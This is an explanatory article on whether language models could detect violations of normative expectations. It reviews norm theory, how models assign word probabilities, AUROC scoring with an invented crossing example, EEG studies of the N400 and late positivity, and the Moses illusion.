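# Can Language Models Detect When a Situation Violates Normative Expectations?

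## What a normative expectation is and how its violation can be detected

A normative expectation is a belief that other people think one ought to behave in a certain way and may disapprove if one does not. Such beliefs support a group's norms, which are its informal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. People usually notice when somebody breaks a norm. Language models, the text-predicting computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may also be able to detect this, because they have learned from an enormous body of writing about how people behave and what others think of it. A program that can do this could help with review, since it can read more than any person could and might pick out the few events that someone ought to look at.

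Whether it can do so depends on what exactly it picks out. Take four versions of one scene, a woman at a pedestrian crossing.

| Version | What happens | Would people expect it? | Would people disapprove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | She waits for the light to turn green and walks across. | Yes | No |
| Rare but harmless | She waits for green and crosses on stilts. | No | No |
| Senseless | She waits for the light to turn hungry and walks across. | No | No |
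| Wrong but common | She crosses on red, like most people at that corner. | Yes | Yes |

A detector of surprising events would flag the stilts and the hungry light but miss the crossing on red. The last row also assumes that people in the town object to crossing on red. If nobody objected, it would break the traffic law but no social norm.

### Two kinds of expectation

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes the two kinds of belief in the table. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough of the relevant group follows the rule. The term can also cover any belief about what will happen, such as that the light will turn green. A normative expectation is a belief that enough of the group thinks one ought to follow the rule and may punish those who do not. How many people count as "enough" varies with the rule and the person, and it is rarely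 everyone.

"They will wait" is a first-order belief about behaviour, while "They think I should wait" is a second-order belief about what other people believe. The second-order belief is also distinct from one's own opinion of the rule. Bicchieri describes groups in a state of pluralistic ignorance, where most members privately dislike a norm, see everyone else comply, and conclude that everyone else endorses it. Each member then holds the normative expectation even though few of them approve of the norm. "Is this wrong?" and "Would people here think this wrong?" therefore measure different things and can have different answers.

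Social psychologists make a similar distinction. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) call what most people do the descriptive norm and what most people approve or disapprove of the injunctive norm. They chose littering for their experiments because a widely held rule forbids it and people do it anyway. In one study they put handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital garage and watched 139 returning visitors. When the researchers had scattered litter on the floor, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when the researchers had cleaned it. The general rule against littering applied in both settings, but the evidence of how people behaved there differed.

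Counting how often people do something therefore does not reveal which norms exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts rules of fairness with brushing one's teeth in the morning, a habit nearly everyone has regardless of what others do or expect. It also cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found few, even though the rule of reciprocity explained much of what the Ik did.

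### Kinds of violation

A semantic violation is a word or event that does not fit the meaning of its context or what people know of the world. *Category Mistakes Electrified* (Mankowitz, 2023) discusses a set of test sentences that shows the difference between these two kinds of violation. "The Dutch trains are yellow" is true. "The Dutch trains are white" is false and violates world knowledge. Trains could be white, so only a reader who knows the Dutch railways will object. "The Dutch trains are sour" violates meaning, because sourness is not a property that trains can have. A word can also be unexpected without violating anything. Most readers expect a bill to be due at the end of the month, but "at the end of the hour" also makes sense.

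A norm violation is an act that breaks a shared moral or social rule for the situation, whether or not the act is rare. It requires someone who could have done otherwise, so a sour train doesn't count, because nobody is to blame for it. The situation is part of the rule. For example, people learn to accept gifts but not bribes, even though both may involve handing over the same envelope.

Psychologists commonly divide norm violations into conventional and moral ones, following experiments that Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Turiel's group told children about a misdeed and asked whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. Children typically said that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the rule changed, but that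 hitting another child would still be wrong. Most drew this distinction by their fourth birthday. In the crossing example, walking on red over an empty road would probably be a conventional violation, because it would stop being wrong if the city dropped the rule, while pushing a stranger into the traffic would still be wrong.

Turiel held that moral violations involve harm, injustice or infringed rights, but later evidence has put that in doubt. In two studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rates as methodologically careful, participants considered acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. They called many of these acts harmless but still gave the "moral" pattern of answers. Defenders of the link to harm reply that people may see victims where researchers see none. One team asked about a dinner guest who spits into his own glass before drinking, and 71% of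 participants said the act affected other guests badly. The dispute is unresolved, and anyone who labels test cases as moral or conventional takes a side in it.

Bicchieri instead distinguishes conventions, social norms and moral norms by people's motives for following them. People follow a convention, such as a shared sign language, because others follow it and they want to coordinate. They follow a social norm only if others follow it and expect them to do the same. A moral norm applies regardless of what others do or expect. Someone may excuse unpaid dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier cannot excuse killing prisoners by saying that the rest of the unit did it. By this account, the rule against pyjamas at school, which Turiel counts as conventional, looks more like a social norm, because teachers and classmates disapprove of those who break it.

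### Why the unexpected and the forbidden overlap

Rare acts are often also considered inappropriate, which makes rarity a tempting sign of a norm violation. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares ratings of 150 behaviours, each in a particular setting, and finds a correlation of 0.84 between how common people think a behaviour is and how appropriate they think it is. Perceived commonness therefore accounts statistically for about 70% of the variation in appropriateness (0.84 squared). The relationship has exceptions, such as walking on stilts, which is rare but acceptable, and crossing on red, which is common but forbidden.

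Norms change what people do, and people probably also infer what is right from what is common. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites an experiment in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that a group usually listens to one kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, with explanations such as "that's not allowed". This inference seems to be weaker for bad acts than for neutral ones. In an experiment with adults, *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* finds that an act seems more acceptable when more individuals perform it, but the effect was statistically significant only for acts that were neutral to begin with.

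In everyday language, people also use "normal" to mix what is usual with what is good. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked one group of people how much television the average person watches in a day, another what the ideal amount would be, and a third what a normal amount would be. Estimates were about four hours for the average and about three for the normal amount. Across 20 such topics, including cheating on taxes, the "normal" figure fell between the average and the ideal in 70% of cases. So a person or a model that calls an event "not normal" may mean that it is unusual, that it is bad, or a mixture of the two, and researchers can't tell which from that answer alone.

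### How a language model processes a sentence

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. In each of a series of layers, the model updates the vector at every position, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions, so the vector for "light" can come to represent a traffic light rather than a lamp. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. From the final vector at the last position, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of token w is exp(z_w) divided by the sum of exp(z_v) over all tokens v. After "She waits for the light to turn", a good model gives "green" a high probability and "hungry" a very low one. To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text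 and repeats the process. Developers train the model by adjusting the numbers that control its layers until it assigns high probability to the words that actually come next in a vast collection of text. Further training shapes how it answers questions and follows instructions. A violation of a normative expectation could therefore show up in the probabilities, which researchers usually express as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. It could also show up in the activations, which researchers can read with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect it.

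### What "detect" can mean

The weakest claim is that some internal signal differs. For example, electrodes on a person's scalp record different responses to "yellow" and "sour", or a model's activations differ between the two sentences. Any two sentences produce different activations, so one such difference shows little by itself. It is more informative if it recurs over many pairs that are alike in everything except the violation. A null result is also hard to interpret. As Mankowitz notes, scalp electrodes pick up only large populations of neurons that are active together and suitably arranged, so a brain may register a violation without any visible change in the recording.

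A stronger claim is that an experimenter or a probe can identify, from the signal alone, which new cases contain a violation. This establishes that the signal contains the information, but the system itself may not use it.

A person or model can also report a violation, by stating that something is wrong, or act on it, by objecting, refusing or calling for help. People readily do one without the other. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had 871 people rate everyday misdeeds taken from online posts. They judged 73% of the situations morally wrong. Yet when they chose responses for an onlooker, "do nothing" made up 60% of their choices if the onlooker was a stranger to the wrongdoer, and 22% if the onlooker was family or a close friend. Strangers often lack the standing to interfere, so keeping quiet can itself follow a norm, and an observer who sees no intervention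 cannot conclude that nobody noticed the violation.

Reports of a violation are also harder to interpret when someone has asked for them, because a question such as "Did she do anything wrong?" suggests that there may be a fault to find. A model that answers correctly has shown that it can judge the case, but not that it would have remarked on the act unprompted, for example while translating a letter that describes it. Brain recordings partly avoid this problem because experimenters can take them while people simply read.

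Questions can also change the behaviour under study. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had groups of language-model agents play a game in which each agent decides how much of its money to put into a common pot. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable, and included the answers in its later prompts. Contributions rose in all four model families they tested, so the researchers treat their questions as an intervention as well as a measurement. The question about acceptability asked what the agent itself considered socially acceptable, but a normative expectation strictly involves a belief about other people's beliefs.

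### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector gives each of ten scenes at the crossing a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and five of the scenes contain violations. The scenes and scores are invented.

| Score | Scene | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A man pushes a stranger into the road | Yes |
| 9 | A woman crosses on stilts, on green | No |
| 8 | A man spits at a cyclist | Yes |
| 7 | A boy snatches a bag | Yes |
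| 6 | A woman carries a long ladder across, on green | No |
| 5 | A driver parks across the crossing | Yes |
| 4 | A man sings as he crosses, on green | No |
| 3 | A woman walks a dog across, on green | No |
| 2 | A man crosses on red with the crowd | Yes |
| 1 | A woman crosses on green | No |

A detector's hit rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because both depend on the threshold chosen for flagging a scene. If the detector flags every scene that scores 7 or more, it catches three of the five violations (a 60% hit rate) and wrongly flags one of the five harmless scenes, the stilts (a 20% false-alarm rate). Lowering the threshold to 5 raises the hit rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 40%. The detector catches the remaining violation, crossing on red, only when the threshold drops to 2, and it then also flags four of the five harmless scenes.

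AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls, and the area beneath it equals the chance that the detector scores a random violation above a random harmless case, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(violation score > harmless score) + ½ P(scores equal)

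Pairing each of the five violations with each of the five harmless scenes gives 25 pairs. The push scores higher than all five harmless scenes, the spitting and the theft each score higher than four, the parked car higher than three, and the crossing on red higher than one. The violation therefore scores higher in 17 of the 25 pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

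The figure depends heavily on which cases the tester included. If the tester leaves out the stilts and the crossing on red, the same detector ranks 15 of the 16 remaining pairs correctly and its AUROC rises to 0.94. When every violation in a test set is strange and every harmless case is ordinary, the tester cannot tell whether the detector is picking up wrongdoing or rarity. AUROC also doesn't depend on how often violations occur. Where they are rare, most of the cases flagged for review can be harmless even if the false-alarm rate is low.

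## How quickly the human brain responds to senseless and to wrongful events

Within about half a second of reading a word, a person's brain responds differently depending on whether the word fits. Electrodes on the scalp can detect this difference before the person says or presses anything. Experimenters first used them to study senseless sentences, and later statements that readers find objectionable, behaviour that doesn't suit its setting, and short stories about wrongdoing. Their results show that wrongful events also affect the brain quickly. It is much less clear whether the brain is responding to the wrongness itself or to the surprise and emotion that usually come with it.

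### How researchers obtain a brain response to a word

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the small voltages that large groups of neurons produce at the scalp. When a person reads a word on a screen, other brain activity, blinks and muscle movements swamp the response to it. Researchers therefore show the person many words of one kind, cut out the stretch of recording around each word, align the stretches at the moment the word appeared and average them. Activity with no fixed timing relative to the word tends to cancel out, leaving the event-related potential (ERP), the average electrical response to that kind of word.

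If every stretch contains the same response plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ, averaging N stretches preserves the full response and reduces the noise to σ/√N. For example, averaging over 30 words reduces noise of 10 microvolts (millionths of a volt) to 1.8 microvolts. That is still larger than the effects in the experiments described here, most of which are between 0.5 and 1.5 microvolts. Averaging over 33 people as well would reduce the noise to about 0.3 microvolts if everyone responded alike. ERP effects are therefore usually averages over a group of people and a set of words.

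Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations*. They showed each sentence in 400-millisecond segments, with a 200-millisecond blank between segments, and recorded from 32 electrodes 512 times a second. They cut out the stretch of recording from 200 milliseconds before each critical word to 1,200 milliseconds after it. They subtracted the average voltage before the word from each stretch, so that every stretch started near zero, and discarded stretches with large swings. They then averaged the voltage within a few time windows, such as 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word.

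The most important parts of the curve here are the N400 and the late positivity. The N400 is a negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it is larger when the word fits its context poorly. The late positivity is a positive deflection that starts about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word and can last for several hundred more. Researchers call it the LPC or LPP, and many link it to evaluation or emotion.

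ERPs are good for timing the brain's responses. If the curves for two kinds of word separate at 200 milliseconds, the brain has distinguished between them by then. It may have done so earlier in a way that the electrodes didn't detect, so 200 milliseconds is an upper limit on the time it took.

EEG recordings are much better at showing when the brain responds than what the response means. The voltage at an electrode sums activity from many sources, so simultaneous negative and positive deflections can cancel each other out. The same deflection can also have several causes. A researcher who sees a late positivity after a wrongful word can conclude that the reader was making a moral evaluation only if nothing else produces a late positivity.

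### Senseless words and false statements

Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered the N400 while recording the brain activity of people reading sentences with odd endings. In *Reading Senseless Sentences* (1980), they reported that a word such as "dog" in "He took his coffee with cream and dog" produced a negative deflection about 400 milliseconds after it appeared. A sensible ending in unusually large type produced a late positivity instead. Both endings would have surprised the readers, so surprise alone does not produce an N400. The word has to be hard to connect with the meaning of what came before.

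Kutas and Hillyard found in 1984 that the N400 grows as a word becomes less expected, even in sentences that make sense. The word "hour" in "The bill is due at the end of the hour" should therefore produce a larger N400 than "month" would in its place.

The sentences about yellow, white and sour Dutch trains come from an experiment by Hagoort and colleagues (2004), *Integration of Word Meaning and World Knowledge in Language Comprehension*. Dutch readers showed a larger N400 to "white", which made the sentence false, and to "sour", which made it meaningless, than to "yellow". The two effects had about the same timing, so the readers' brains registered the false statement about as fast as the meaningless one.

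The N400 is hard to interpret in research on norms. Wrongful acts are often uncommon, so an N400 after one may mean only that the reader expected something else.

### Statements that clash with a reader's values

One way around this problem is to find two groups who object to opposite things. In *Right or Wrong?* (2009), Van Berkum, Holleman and colleagues recruited 21 members of a strict Christian party in the Netherlands and 22 non-religious people who voted for parties with opposing programmes. All were men, because the Christian party admitted only men at the time. They read survey statements one word at a time and then rated their agreement. A typical pair was "I think euthanasia is an acceptable course of action" and the same sentence with "unacceptable". The first version would clash with the values of most of the Christians, and the second with those of most of the others.

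The researchers chose 90 such statements from a pool of 158, after an online survey of 300 men had confirmed that the two groups disagreed about them. The critical words in the two versions were similar in length and frequency. The two groups objected to opposite words, so if both responded the same way to the word they objected to, a difference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" themselves could not explain it.

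Both groups showed the same sequence of responses. Compared with a word that agreed with the reader's values, a word that clashed with them produced a positive shift of 0.50 microvolts between 200 and 250 milliseconds, a small N400 effect of the same size around 400 milliseconds, and a late positivity of 0.46 microvolts between 500 and 650 milliseconds. The critical word stayed on the screen for about 550 milliseconds on average, so the first response came while it was still visible. In 90 control statements, the same words came before the topic, as in "I think it is acceptable that people consider euthanasia", so readers did not yet know what was being called acceptable. None of the three effects appeared in these statements.

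For these figures, Van Berkum and colleagues left out statements on which a reader had answered moderately or disagreed with his own group. When they put the moderate answers back in, all three effects shrank to about a third of a microvolt. They took this as support for their interpretation, since milder disagreement should produce smaller effects.

The response at 200 to 250 milliseconds is the most quotable result but also the least secure. The researchers had not predicted it and wrote that they could only speculate about its function. They suggested that it is the start of one long positivity, which the N400 briefly cancels out around 400 milliseconds and which then reappears. If so, the brain produced two overlapping responses rather than three separate stages.

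The N400 effect has several possible explanations too. A man who opposes euthanasia may expect the word "unacceptable" after "I think euthanasia is an", which makes "acceptable" a less expected word. His dislike of the unfolding statement could also make him process the word more intensively. Or the value he places on euthanasia may be part of what the word means to him, so the sentence fails to make sense, much as coffee with dog does. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also measured a clash with the reader's own values, not with a normative expectation. A strict Christian in the Netherlands who rejects divorce still knows that most of the country finds it acceptable.

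### Wrongdoing in short stories

In *Online processing of moral transgressions*, Leuthold, Filik and colleagues (2015) had people read short stories about everyday life instead of answering a survey. The beginning of a story determined whether the last sentence described acceptable behaviour or a transgression, such as cheating on a partner. Other stories contained violations of world knowledge. In one, a woman is served a plate of snails, which is fine if she ordered a French speciality but odd if she asked for the local dish at a restaurant in southern Germany.

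Both types of violation increased a positive deflection about 200 milliseconds after the critical word. From about 320 milliseconds, the responses went in opposite directions, with knowledge violations producing a larger N400 and moral violations producing a late positivity. Leuthold and colleagues think the late positivity reflects readers quickly sorting the event into good or bad without being told to.

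This is better evidence for a difference in kind than the survey experiment offers. If moral and factual violations differed only in how much they surprised readers, we would expect deflections of different sizes in the same direction. But the transgressions and the factual errors appeared in different sentences with different critical words, and they also differed in emotional content, as with infidelity and snails. Meng and colleagues later designed their experiment to remove the first problem.

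### Behaviour in the wrong place

In a separate series of experiments, *How Culture Gets Embrained* (Mu, Kitayama and colleagues, 2015) studied more conventional social norms by varying where a behaviour happens. For example, cycling is normal in a bike lane, a weak violation on a sidewalk and a strong violation on a freeway. Because the same behaviours occur in all three conditions, the words for them cannot account for a difference in response.

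In later versions of the task, the participant reads the name of a place and then sees a photograph of it. Two seconds later, the behaviour word appears on the photograph for 900 milliseconds. After an 800-millisecond pause, the participant rates the behaviour on a scale from 1 (normal) to 4 (very violating). The pause keeps brain activity related to answering separate from the brain's response to the word.

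Mu and colleagues tested 25 people in the United States and 25 in China. Norm violations increased the N400, and at some electrodes, mainly near the front of the head, the increase was larger in the Chinese group. This fitted the theory that some cultures are "tight", with strict norms and frequent punishment, while others are "loose". Goto and colleagues (2022) later tested about 30 people per group and did not find the cultural difference.

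Salvador, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations*, repeated the comparison with many more people. They tested 450 students and had usable recordings from 375, of whom 197 were European Americans and 178 were Japanese. Norm violations again produced an N400. Its average size did not differ detectably between the two groups (p = .814; if there were no true difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 81% of the time). The Japanese students, however, said their country's norms were tighter and rated the violations as more serious, at 3.50 for strong ones against 3.17 among the Americans.

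The researchers had expected a cultural difference mainly among people with certain variants of DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor. They found an interaction between gene and culture (p = .015), which explained about 1.6% of the variation in the N400 effect. Among the Japanese, the 28 carriers of the variants had an average effect of −1.31 microvolts, compared with −0.01 for the other 150. Among the Americans, the two groups did not differ reliably. The theory most directly predicted a larger response in Japanese carriers than in American carriers, but that difference was not significant. Instead, Japanese non-carriers responded significantly less than American non-carriers. Salvador and colleagues propose that a vigilant minority enforces the norms in a tight society, so that everyone else can pay less attention, but they acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for this. The genetic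 result needs replication because only 28 Japanese participants carried the variants.

The students in this experiment rated weak violations at 2.51 and strong ones at 3.33, but the N400 did not differ between them (p = .633). In both countries, people whose ratings separated violations from normal behaviour more sharply did not have a larger N400 effect. Most clearly, the 150 Japanese non-carriers showed practically no N400 effect as a group, yet they gave strong violations an average rating of 3.51 out of 4. People can evidently recognise a norm violation without this brain response showing up in the group average.

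The response also depends on the person's state of mind. In *When norm violations are spontaneously detected*, Salvador, Mu and colleagues (2020) gave 91 American students a version of the task after flashing words at them for 62 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to read. One group saw relationship words, such as "friend" and "together", and the other saw neutral words, such as "table". The N400 effect was −1.61 microvolts in the relationship group and −0.52 in the neutral group. In the relationship group, it was also larger among students who believed that American norms are tight (a correlation of −0.46, negative because a larger N400 is a more negative voltage), but that belief made no reliable difference in the neutral group. Psychologists dispute how well such priming effects replicate, which is a reason for caution. *Residential Mobility Decreases Neural Responses to Social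 Norm Violation* reports a related experiment, in which the N400 to norm violations was smaller in a condition about moving home than in one about staying put.

These results could still reflect empirical expectations rather than normative ones. Hardly anyone cycles on a freeway or sings in a hospital, so the violating behaviours were unusual as well as inappropriate, and the word "singing" also fits poorly with a picture of a hospital ward. To separate rarity from wrongness, the task would need rare but harmless behaviours for comparison, like crossing the road on stilts. Poor fit could also explain why the N400 didn't grow with severity, since cycling on a sidewalk and cycling on a freeway may both fit poorly enough to produce the full response. Salvador and colleagues cite Mu's finding that the N400 to norm violations is distinct from the one to semantic violations. That would rule out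 a simple mismatch in meaning, but not the possibility that people respond to rarity.

### The same words in three contexts

In a 2026 experiment, Meng and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far of senseless and wrongful events. They kept the critical sentence the same and changed only the sentence before it. In one example, the critical sentence was "So she sped up the car immediately", and they examined the brain response to "sped up".

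| Version | What has just happened | Average moral rating (1 to 5) | Average plausibility rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral violation | Schoolchildren start to cross in front of Rose's car | 1.62 | 2.73 |
| Semantic violation | Rose finds that her car has no petrol | 2.81 | 1.64 |
| Neutral | Rose realises on the way to work that she will be late | 3.72 | 4.70 |

The ratings come from people who did not take part in the brain recordings and are averaged over all 90 sets of sentences. Raters found the wrongful events less plausible than the neutral ones and the senseless events less moral than the neutral ones, which shows how hard it is to vary one property alone. The researchers had also selected the sets so that the moral violation was the most emotionally moving version.

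The recordings came from 33 native English speakers, with five others excluded because their recordings were too noisy. Each person read 30 sentences of each type, mixed with 30 harmless fillers, and never saw the same set twice. They read for comprehension, and nobody asked them about right and wrong until the recording was over. About half of the items were followed by a simple factual question, such as whether a character had kept her job, and readers answered 97% of these correctly.

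Neither violation had an effect around 200 milliseconds, so the early responses in the Dutch and German experiments did not recur here. More surprisingly, neither violation increased the N400 above the neutral level. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, the voltage was 0.38 microvolts lower for semantic violations than for neutral sentences, a difference in the expected direction that could easily be due to chance (p = .27). Moral violations shifted the voltage in the opposite direction, making it 1.16 microvolts more positive than for semantic violations (p < .001).

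This positivity continued between 500 and 900 milliseconds, when the two kinds of violation averaged 0.74 microvolts above neutral at electrodes towards the back of the head, and the moral violations were 1.10 microvolts above the semantic ones. Together, these estimates put the moral violations about 1.3 microvolts above neutral and the semantic violations only about 0.2, so nearly all of the late effect at these electrodes came from the moral violations. The semantic violations seemed to have a later positivity nearer the front of the head, but the statistical test did not support a difference in location.

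The sentence about a car speeding up without petrol may have produced no N400 because the violation was too mild. Speeding up is a normal thing to do with a car, and the reader has to combine two sentences to see the problem. The recordings could register predictability, because across individual sentences the N400 was larger for words that a language model calculated to be less probable. Meng and colleagues also suspect that a late positivity began early and cancelled the N400. As cancellation would predict, they found that people with a more positive response between 300 and 500 milliseconds also had a more positive response later (correlations of about 0.65 for both kinds of violation). But this evidence is modest, because slow drifts tend to make neighbouring parts of a single recording correlate anyway.

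The researchers then tested whether the late positivity depended on how wrong an event was or on how implausible it was. Moral and plausibility ratings correlated at 0.49, so they put both into one model of the response to each sentence:

late positivity = constant + a × moral rating + b × plausibility rating + differences between readers + differences between sentences + noise

Removing only the moral rating made the model fit clearly worse (χ² = 18.84, p < .0001), while removing only the plausibility rating left the fit about as good as before (χ² = 2.10, p = .15). Moral ratings therefore explained something about the late positivity that plausibility ratings did not, but the reverse did not hold.

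This is the best evidence in the experiment that the brain was not just responding to implausibility, but it does not rule out an emotional response. The analysis did not include ratings of how moving each sentence was, and these correlated strongly with the moral ratings. A story in which a driver accelerates towards children is upsetting, and the late positivity may reflect that. The researchers say that their findings fit either interpretation.

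After the recording, the readers themselves also rated how acceptable each wrongful event was. Events that a reader judged more harshly tended to produce a larger positivity in that reader, but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = .14). The test was demanding because it used only the moral violations, and people disapproved of nearly all of them.

Meng and colleagues call their results tentative. Their sample may have been too small, which makes both the effects they found and those they did not find less certain. Because the researchers kept the critical words identical, they had to change the contexts, which could differ in how strongly they prepared the reader for the word or in how emotional they were.

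### Judging and plain reading

In some of these experiments people judged every item, while in others they only read. The N400 to wrongful events seems to vary with the task.

| Experiment | What participants did | N400 to wrongful events? | Late positivity to wrongful events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Berkum and colleagues, 2009 | Rated their agreement | Yes, small | Yes |
| Salvador and colleagues, 2020 | Rated how violating an act was | Yes, but weak without priming | No analysis |
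| Salvador and colleagues, 2025 | Rated how violating an act was | Yes | No analysis |
| Leuthold and colleagues, 2015 | Read | No | Yes |
| Meng and colleagues, 2026 | Read | No | Yes |

The experiments don't establish that a request for judgement causes the N400, because they also differ in their materials. The first used opinions, the next two used photographs with single words, and the last two used stories. A request for judgement may still play a role. Someone who knows that a rating scale is coming may form an expectation about the answer while still reading, so a clashing word would be unexpected.

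Psychologists in Tübingen made a better comparison by using the same stories, similar to Leuthold's, with different tasks. When readers had to decide whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, the late positivity to transgressions disappeared and a negative shift appeared towards the front of the head. When other readers had to say whether the stories moved them emotionally, there were signs of the positivity again. The brain response to the same wrongful act therefore depended partly on the reader's task. The negative shift during moral judgement was not a standard N400, so the pattern in the table probably has more than one cause.

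People can respond to wrongdoing without looking for it. Salvador and colleagues warned in 2020 that the N400 they measured might depend on the instruction to judge norm violations, and suggested asking people whether a behaviour happens indoors or outdoors instead. *Temporal dynamics of implicit moral evaluation* describes such an experiment, in which 66 adults viewed scenes of intentional harm, accidental harm and neutral actions and judged only whether each scene was indoors or outdoors. Their brain responses to harmful scenes differed from those to neutral scenes at about 170 and 250 milliseconds.

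Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, used the visual mismatch response, an ERP component that follows an unannounced change in what a person is seeing. They presented moral and immoral stimuli in blocks, then reversed their roles so that each type served as the change. Only the immoral stimuli produced an early mismatch response, and its size did not depend on whether the stimuli were relevant to the participant's task. If rarity alone explained the response, the moral stimuli should have produced it too.

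### Whether the brain has a separate detector for wrongness

The experiments with stories are fair evidence that the brain responds differently to wrongful events than to senseless ones. In Germany, the two kinds of violation shifted the voltage in opposite directions, and in Florida, the same words produced different responses depending on whether they described something wrong or something implausible. It would be a much stronger claim that the brain has a dedicated detector for wrongness, because such a detector would have to respond to the wrongness itself and not to anything else wrongful events have in common.

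The late positivity is a poor candidate for a marker of wrongdoing, because many other things also produce it. In a 1980 experiment, words in large type were enough. Meng and colleagues list grammatical errors, irony, switches from one language to another and some plainly senseless words as triggers. Emotional words can produce it without any wrongdoing, and in the Tübingen experiments, stories about bad news with no moral content did so more reliably than stories about transgressions.

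The very early responses have a similar weakness. In the indoor and outdoor task, the responses at 170 and 250 milliseconds occurred for both accidental and intentional harm, and the difference between the two emerged only later. The researchers interpret the early responses as rapid processing of what happened to the victim. Since a person hurt in an accident may not have been wronged by anyone, these responses reflect harm rather than wrongdoing. They could still help a person notice trouble quickly, but working out whether anyone is to blame takes further processing.

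A brain response that detects wrongness should also be stronger for worse acts and vary with the person's own opinion of them. The N400 in the place-and-behaviour task showed neither pattern. The late positivity did vary with other people's moral ratings, but its relationship to the readers' own ratings was too weak to distinguish from chance. Noise may be hiding a real relationship in both cases.

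The experiments also produced conflicting results. Meng and colleagues count four earlier studies that found an N400 for both semantic violations and violations of social or emotional expectations, and two that found it for semantic violations only. Results for the late positivity are just as inconsistent. Some experiments found it for moral violations, some found no effect, and some found a positivity elsewhere on the head. Small samples, different materials and overlapping deflections could all contribute to these differences.

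On this evidence, the brain probably registers many wrongful events within 200 to 400 milliseconds through general processes that respond to poor fit, harm and emotional importance. The combination of these processes differs from the one for a senseless word. An experiment could test this by comparing common wrongful acts that provoke little emotion in most readers, such as crossing on red with the crowd, with harmless acts that are as rare as the usual violations. It would also have to ask readers what they think other people would disapprove of, because the ratings in the earlier experiments measured participants' own agreement, how moral an act was, or how far it violated a norm, and so do not isolate normative expectations.

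## How reliably people notice violations and agree about them

Average brain responses like those in the previous section can show a clear effect even if readers notice only seven violations out of ten. A person may also notice a violation without producing a brain response that researchers can distinguish from noise. To find out how reliably people notice violations, researchers have to look at individual trials, where one person encounters one violation.

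### Averages and single trials

Suppose violations shift the voltage by 1.5 microvolts, which is at the upper end of the effects described so far, and each trial has the same 10 microvolts of noise as in the previous section's example. An experimenter averages N responses to violations and N responses to harmless words. The chance that the average for violations is the larger one is

P = Φ(1.5 × √N / (10 × √2))

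where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and √2 appears because both averages contain noise. With a single word of each kind, P is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. With 30 words of each kind from one person it is 72%, and with 30 words from each of 33 people it exceeds 99.9%. An effect can therefore be almost certain in a group average and nearly invisible in a single trial. A computer program can do better than 54% on single trials by combining many electrodes and moments, but it starts from the same noisy recording.

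### Violations that readers miss

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even though they usually know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this mistake the Moses illusion, or more generally a semantic illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) cites the original experiments, in which people fell for 52% of such questions despite knowing the relevant facts. The illusion disappeared when the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon, who has no connection to the story.

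Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people notice the fault but answer anyway to be cooperative. They gave participants 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, warned them that some might be impossible to answer, and included an option for saying so with every question. In the first experiment, 98 students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty questions. In the second, 200 people online did so for about 53%. Ignorance explained little of this, because a later knowledge test showed that leaving out the questions on which a person lacked the relevant fact lowered the rate only from 54% to 52%.

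A financial incentive to be careful reduced the illusion a little, but most of it remained. In a third experiment, some students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. They gave the "Moses" answer to 40% of the faulty questions, compared with 48% among students without the incentive.

These experiments also measured false alarms, because participants could reject a sound question. In the first experiment, they chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones. In the second, where the option read "This question can't be answered in this form", the figures were about 33% and 2%. Some participants in the first experiment may have used "can't say" to mean "I don't know", which would inflate both of its figures.

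One explanation is that people compare only part of a question with what they remember, and accept a partial match. Moses is a biblical figure like Noah, so people accept him in Noah's place. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007) applies a similar idea to the sentence "The judge sentenced the victim to 10 years". Victims belong in a courtroom and judges sentence people, so a reader can form a coherent picture without checking who went to prison. For the same reason, a reader might not notice a bribe that a report calls a "consulting fee", although these experiments did not test norm violations.

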